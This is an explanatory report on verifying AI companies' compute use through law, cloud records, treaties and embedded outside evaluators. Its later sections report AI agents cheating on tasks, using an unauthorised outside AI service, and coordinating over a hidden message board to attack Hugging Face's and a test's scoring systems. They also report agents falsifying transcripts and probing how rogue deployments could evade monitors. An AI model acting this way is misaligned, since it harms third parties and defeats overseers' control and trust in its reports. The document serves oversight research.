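US state laws use training compute mainly to decide which companies have to disclose other information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights. They must also send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law does not require them to publish how much compute they used.

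California's rule on stolen model weights is also narrower than the EU's. Under SB 53, a developer has to report a theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, whereas the Commission's guidelines treat the theft itself as a serious incident.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates similar duties but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The other two measures concern audits.

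| Measure | Who it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Compute and energy records on request, and notice above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for the largest | Safety plans, reports on new models, and incident reports, usually within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety plans, and incident reports within 72 hours |
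| California AB 1405, as introduced in 2025 | AI auditors | Enrolment with a state agency |
| Illinois SB 315 | AI developers | Independent audits from 2028 |

An independent audit could help an outside inspector more than a published plan, because the auditor sees internal records. How much the inspector learns about memory or compute will depend on whether the auditor has to examine chip records or only the company's safety procedures.

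Under President Biden's 2023 executive order, the federal government planned to collect compute figures directly from developers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes a companion plan to require cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and tell the government when one of them trained a highly capable model. The paper proposes extending this requirement to domestic customers. Neither the developer rule nor the cloud rule was final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

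The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. A signatory that lets auditors in may give them useful evidence, but the accord gives outsiders no legally enforceable right of access.

### When an American inspector needs a warrant

Even with a disclosure law, a US agency cannot enter a data centre at will. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches of business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to admit them. Such a warrant is easier to obtain than one in a criminal case because the agency can show that it chose the site under a neutral inspection plan, without evidence that the owner broke a rule.

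The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but applies it narrowly. *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a city ordinance that required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. The Court ruled that a hotel must first have a chance to challenge the demand in front of a neutral decision-maker. It noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and vehicle scrapyards.

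A cloud company's job log is much like a hotel register, since both are a business's own records of who used its facilities and when. A law that gave inspectors these logs on demand would probably need to give the company a similar chance to object, unless the courts accepted AI data centres as a fifth closely regulated industry.

The government has more freedom to look from outside. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the chemical company had refused to let environmental inspectors back into a plant, so the agency photographed it from an aircraft. The Court held that this was not a search. The law on thermal cameras is less clear. *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) required a warrant to scan a home for heat, but the decision rested on the special privacy of the home and did not settle whether scanning an industrial building requires one. The group that filmed xAI's turbines did not face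 this question, because the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government and people acting for it.

### Testing without an invitation

A customer or researcher has no power to demand a provider's records, and may break rules by taking measurements. The first rules they run into are usually the provider's terms of service, which commonly ban reverse engineering and may restrict automated requests. Sending a hundred ordinary prompts to check whether a model is genuine carries little risk, but extracting its hidden width from the model's output scores looks much more like reverse engineering. The provider can close the tester's account for either without going to court.

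Breaking computer-misuse law is more serious because it can lead to prosecution. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted "exceeding authorised access" to mean entering files or other areas of a computer that are off limits. Someone who uses permitted access for a forbidden purpose does not break that rule.

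This helps a tester with a valid account more than one who finds an unprotected Ollama server and sends it commands to learn which model it runs. The server's owner may have forgotten to set a password, which isn't the same as giving permission. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a test for model substitution or inflated bills may not count as security research.

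The Digital Millennium Copyright Act also bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, but exempts good-faith security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a further exemption for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI. The Office found that researchers' difficulties came largely from factors other than this law, such as companies' control over accounts.

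Trade-secret law restricts measurement less than it restricts copying documents. In the US and the EU, people may generally work out a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully, though a contract can forbid this. An employee who copies job logs does not have that defence. But the US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. That protection does not cover posting the logs online.

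Other customers' privacy limits what even a cooperative provider can share. A tester who sends only their own prompts sees nobody else's data, but recomputing a random sample of a service's answers requires real conversations, which may contain medical or financial details. In Europe, the provider needs a lawful basis for giving those conversations to an inspector. Running the check on sealed computers that release only the result would expose less of that data.

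### A safe harbour for researchers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises to independent researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting what they find. The company would not sue them for this work (a legal safe harbour) or close their accounts over it (a technical safe harbour).

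The second promise addresses the problem that tests for dangerous behaviour often look like misuse, so automatic systems may block the researcher halfway through. But a company that exempted everyone claiming to do research would also exempt attackers who made the same claim. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers, so that companies do not just choose the friendliest ones. Researchers whose accounts are closed should also be able to appeal.

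Bounty programmes provide part of this protection. In 2024, for example, Anthropic began offering researchers payment to look for ways around its models' safeguards. Such a programme protects work within its scope, which may not include measuring a model's size or auditing a bill for hidden tokens. A company's promise also cannot bind prosecutors or a cloud company whose machines the test affects.

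### Rented chips and foreign buildings

In a rented data centre, no single party can consent to a full inspection. The cloud company owns the chips and keeps the billing records, while its customer controls the model and the data. Another company may own the building, and the state where it stands decides which officials may enter.

Heim and colleagues find that cloud companies already have much of the information an inspector would want. The companies could probably use billing records and basic data on hardware use to distinguish large-scale training from inference and estimate how much compute a job consumed. They normally cannot tell what data a customer trained on or which safety tests it ran without looking at the customer's code and data. The researchers compare the cloud company's possible role to that of a bank, which must identify its customers and keep records to help prevent money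 laundering.

However, a cloud company cannot always volunteer this information. The US Stored Communications Act generally prohibits public cloud services from giving a government agency a customer's records or stored files without the customer's consent or a legal order. A subpoena is enough for basic details such as names and payments, but the contents of files generally require a warrant. If an AI company owns its data centre, there is no separate cloud company to ask. Heim and colleagues therefore want the same record-keeping rules to cover companies that supply their own computing.

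National borders limit inspections more than requests for documents. A US warrant can compel an American cloud company to hand over data it stores abroad, although European data-protection law may forbid the transfer. But officials need the host state's consent to enter a foreign data centre. Heim and colleagues warn that if only some countries impose oversight, developers may move their work to the others.

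A treaty could provide that consent in advance, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for chemical plants. A member state can request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another, which must admit the inspectors. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and take its own constitution into account. The US law that implements the convention provides for a warrant if the site's owner objects.

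An AI treaty would need similar national laws, so that a company could not block an inspection its government had accepted. It would also have to cover cloud customers, who may have their own rights over the data on the machines. Taps, coils or memory wipes would need explicit permission, because a right to visit a building does not necessarily include a right to attach equipment or interrupt the work done there.

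### A suspected training run

Consider an AI company that sells a chatbot in Europe and rents 10,000 H100s in Texas. A former employee claims that the company used them for 100 days to train a model it never reported. At 40 percent utilisation, the run would have taken

10,000 × 8.64 million seconds × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is more than three times the EU threshold but only a third of California's and New York's, so the run alone would not bring the model under either state's law.

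The employee can report the suspicion through the confidential whistleblower tool described in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The AI Office can then talk to the company informally or send a request under Article 91. It should ask for the job records of those 100 days, the company's compute estimate and the cloud provider's bills, which are especially useful because the company did not write them.

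The company might reply that the chips were serving customers. To check this, the AI Office could compare the job records with the number of tokens billed and ask for any power measurements. If the company says instead that it was improving a model it had already reported, it may not have owed a new notice, because the Commission's guidelines treat all later development by the same provider as part of one model. The provider would still have to update the documentation.

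The company could instead answer that the model was for research and will never go on sale, which is harder to refute. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. But the Commission considers a model to be on the market if the company uses it internally for processes essential to a service it sells. If the hidden model generates training data for the chatbot or runs part of the service, the Commission can argue that the company should have reported it.

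Other laws may be open to a similar reading. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the US and the EU and found that "deploy" could usually be read to include use inside the company. A company facing a large fine would probably contest that interpretation.

If the replies are unconvincing, the AI Office can demand access to the model under Article 92. Finished weights would show that a model exists and how large it is, but not how much computation produced them, so the training records would still matter. If the company failed to notify the Commission, the Commission could fine it and designate the model as a systemic risk. If a case is urgent, the danger is serious and there is initial evidence of a violation, the Commission can keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings.

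None of this gives the Commission a right to enter the building in Texas. It can pressure the AI company by fining it or restricting its access to the European market, but it has little power over the cloud company, which is not the model's provider. If the AI company sold nothing in Europe, the Commission would have no provider to question. It would have to rely on American authorities, who would need their own legal grounds for an investigation and, if the owner refused entry, a warrant.

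## What have companies let outside evaluators see so far?

Outsiders have learned most of what they know about the inside of AI companies through voluntary agreements. The company decides which models, records and staff an evaluator can reach, which largely determines what the evaluator can learn about memory and computing use.

| Level of access | What the evaluator gets | What it can reveal about the footprint |
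|---|---|---|
| Queries only | A model's answers | Speed and behaviour of the machines that produce those answers |
| Internal models and reasoning | Unreleased models and the text they write before answering | Which unreleased models exist and what they can do |
| Logs and staff | Records of past activity, documents and interviews | Which jobs ran, if the company supplies complete records |
| Infrastructure | Internal systems, such as code, monitoring software and job schedulers | How the company allocated its chips, if the evaluator may open the relevant systems |

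OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4. By October 2025 METR had reached the third level at Anthropic, which gave it an unredacted risk report, a draft internal review of that report, and answers from key staff.

### Are queries enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, which only lets evaluators send inputs and read outputs. White-box access opens up the weights and internal calculations, so evaluators can devise stronger attacks, study how the model reaches its answers, and retrain it to look for hidden abilities. The researchers also want evaluators to see the code, the training data and the company's own test results. They argue that secure premises, restricted interfaces and contracts can keep the risk of leaks low.

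*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access. An auditor can easily repeat a query, the same test works on any kind of model, and the results show how the system behaves in practice. Black-box access also carries fewer risks than stronger access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs stronger access.

Queries alone are not enough to measure a footprint, because they give no information about the provider's other chips. With white-box access, an evaluator could determine a model's size by counting the parameters and reading their number format, but not how many copies were running.

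Evaluators used to test a model mostly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a model internally long before then, and that the danger also depends on how well the company monitors it. Apollo evaluates models professionally and wants embedded access for itself, but events at OpenAI in July 2026, described below, support its argument.

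### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's May 2026 report gives the widest look inside several companies at once. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR's evidence on capabilities included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure.

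METR first wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could publish. The companies had no right to approve the public report, though they received a draft a week in advance. A company could also leave the exercise without METR telling anyone, as long as it had not yet approved the use of any of its information.

METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It states that, apart from the redactions it mentions, the companies removed nothing important to those conclusions. It also admits that it set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR writes that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected such decisions.

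The main question was whether agents inside the companies could start a rogue deployment, one that runs without human knowledge or permission. Agents had a motive, because they often cheated on hard tasks and extra computing could help them finish. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes one agent that was told to use a particular model through an account with no credit left. The agent searched the internet for a free AI service and used that instead. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

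An agent could obtain roughly as much computing as the employee it worked for, and could hide this from casual oversight. A METR researcher also spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and found weaknesses, which the company began to fix. 80,000 Hours estimates that an agent might have used enough computing there, unnoticed, to run about one copy of a frontier model. A model the size of Mistral's Large 4, at one byte per parameter, would need eight H200s. That is 0.8 percent of the chips at a 1,000-chip site, well within a metering error of 4 percent.

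Keeping such a deployment going would be much harder. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept it running once the company made shutting it down a priority. An agent would have to keep its access keys working and make its traces consistent across cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring. In tests, agents made obvious mistakes, such as disguising commands in ways that made them more conspicuous.

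An agent that tried to move elsewhere would face other problems. According to 80,000 Hours, nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI could access the weights without a second person's approval. The agent would also need money to rent chips. When Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days to earn as much as it could, it made nothing in any of four attempts. METR nevertheless expected agents to become capable of much more robust rogue deployments within months.

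Neither METR's executive summary nor its progress report lists job schedules, chip-hours or bills among the evidence. The conclusions about computing therefore appear to rest on what the companies told METR and on its own tests of agents. Such evidence can show whether an agent could start a rogue deployment, but METR would have had to account for how the chips were being used to find out whether one was already running.

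METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. As of late November, its list of posts didn't include a second edition, but the list also omits the first, so this is only weak evidence that the exercise hasn't been repeated.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

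OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat. They found that they all used the same store of software packages and turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

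OpenAI gave the investigators the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and raw reasoning. After a first visit of two days, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data and whether anything was missing. OpenAI then invited them back twice and provided a broader set of data.

Even so, three people had only six days on site. To read every transcript, each would have had to read 72 a day, all of them extremely long. They used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR had estimated in July that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

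Several things remained beyond their reach:

- The data left out a small fraction of the agents' messages and activity, and some agents had used other message boards.
- Agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts by making one command look like another. All the cases the investigators saw were small.
- Many agents stopped early on 12 July, and the investigators did not learn why.
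- OpenAI published its own account of the incident, which the investigators had not seen beforehand and had no mandate to confirm.

Because of such falsified commands, an inspector checking computing use could not rely on a transcript to list the jobs an agent had run.

OpenAI also set the scope, excluding earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, and its plans to prevent a repeat. It could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the investigation. The private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations.

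Another redaction removed figures from a passage about the scale of the transcripts. If the figures were token counts, they would have helped an outsider estimate how much computation the agents used.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same that day.

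The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

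METR, which uses its own funding for such assessments, followed in October. Six of its staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The METR staff cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

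Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring agents. The two could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed these in its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not disclose where OpenAI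 had redacted the summary.

In September OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which include time for the company to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control.
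- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.
- **METR** will assess alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that the team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Under those limits, OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to, and if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

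Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the arrangements (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, HeadTopics, 2026, a repost of NPR's report). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of what Altman promised.

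### Why the companies set limits

Every outsider with deep access gives attackers another way in. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but the incidents show why a company might hesitate to let evaluators take data off site. During the summer pilot, OpenAI had staff accompany the two researchers on site, and the devices it lent them never left the building.

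Companies also fear that an evaluator could pass secrets to a rival. Some of the information they most want to protect is relevant to a model's risks, so redactions lead to disputes. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility.

Outside evaluations also take up company staff's time. METR writes that employees at all four companies put substantial effort into the Frontier Risk Report. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's staff had to collect data and answer questions while trying to understand the incident themselves.

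These drawbacks give the companies reasons to refuse, and evaluators know this. Wijk and colleagues write that while editing their report, they were aware it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

### Does the access cover computing?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute information as an example of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. The company offers access for evaluators as an alternative. The exclusions NDTV reports do not include compute records, so METR may be able to see those records, but it is unclear whether it has.

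Excluding model architecture creates a separate problem. Without the layer and head counts, METR couldn't work out how much memory a model's cache should need, even if it knew exactly how many chips served the model.

OpenAI's assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The examples are saved versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with staff. The list is not presented as complete, but it does not include job schedules, chip-hours or cloud bills. METR can study the reinforcement-learning run that OpenAI identifies as its largest, but it would need records covering all the company's chips to confirm that no larger run exists.
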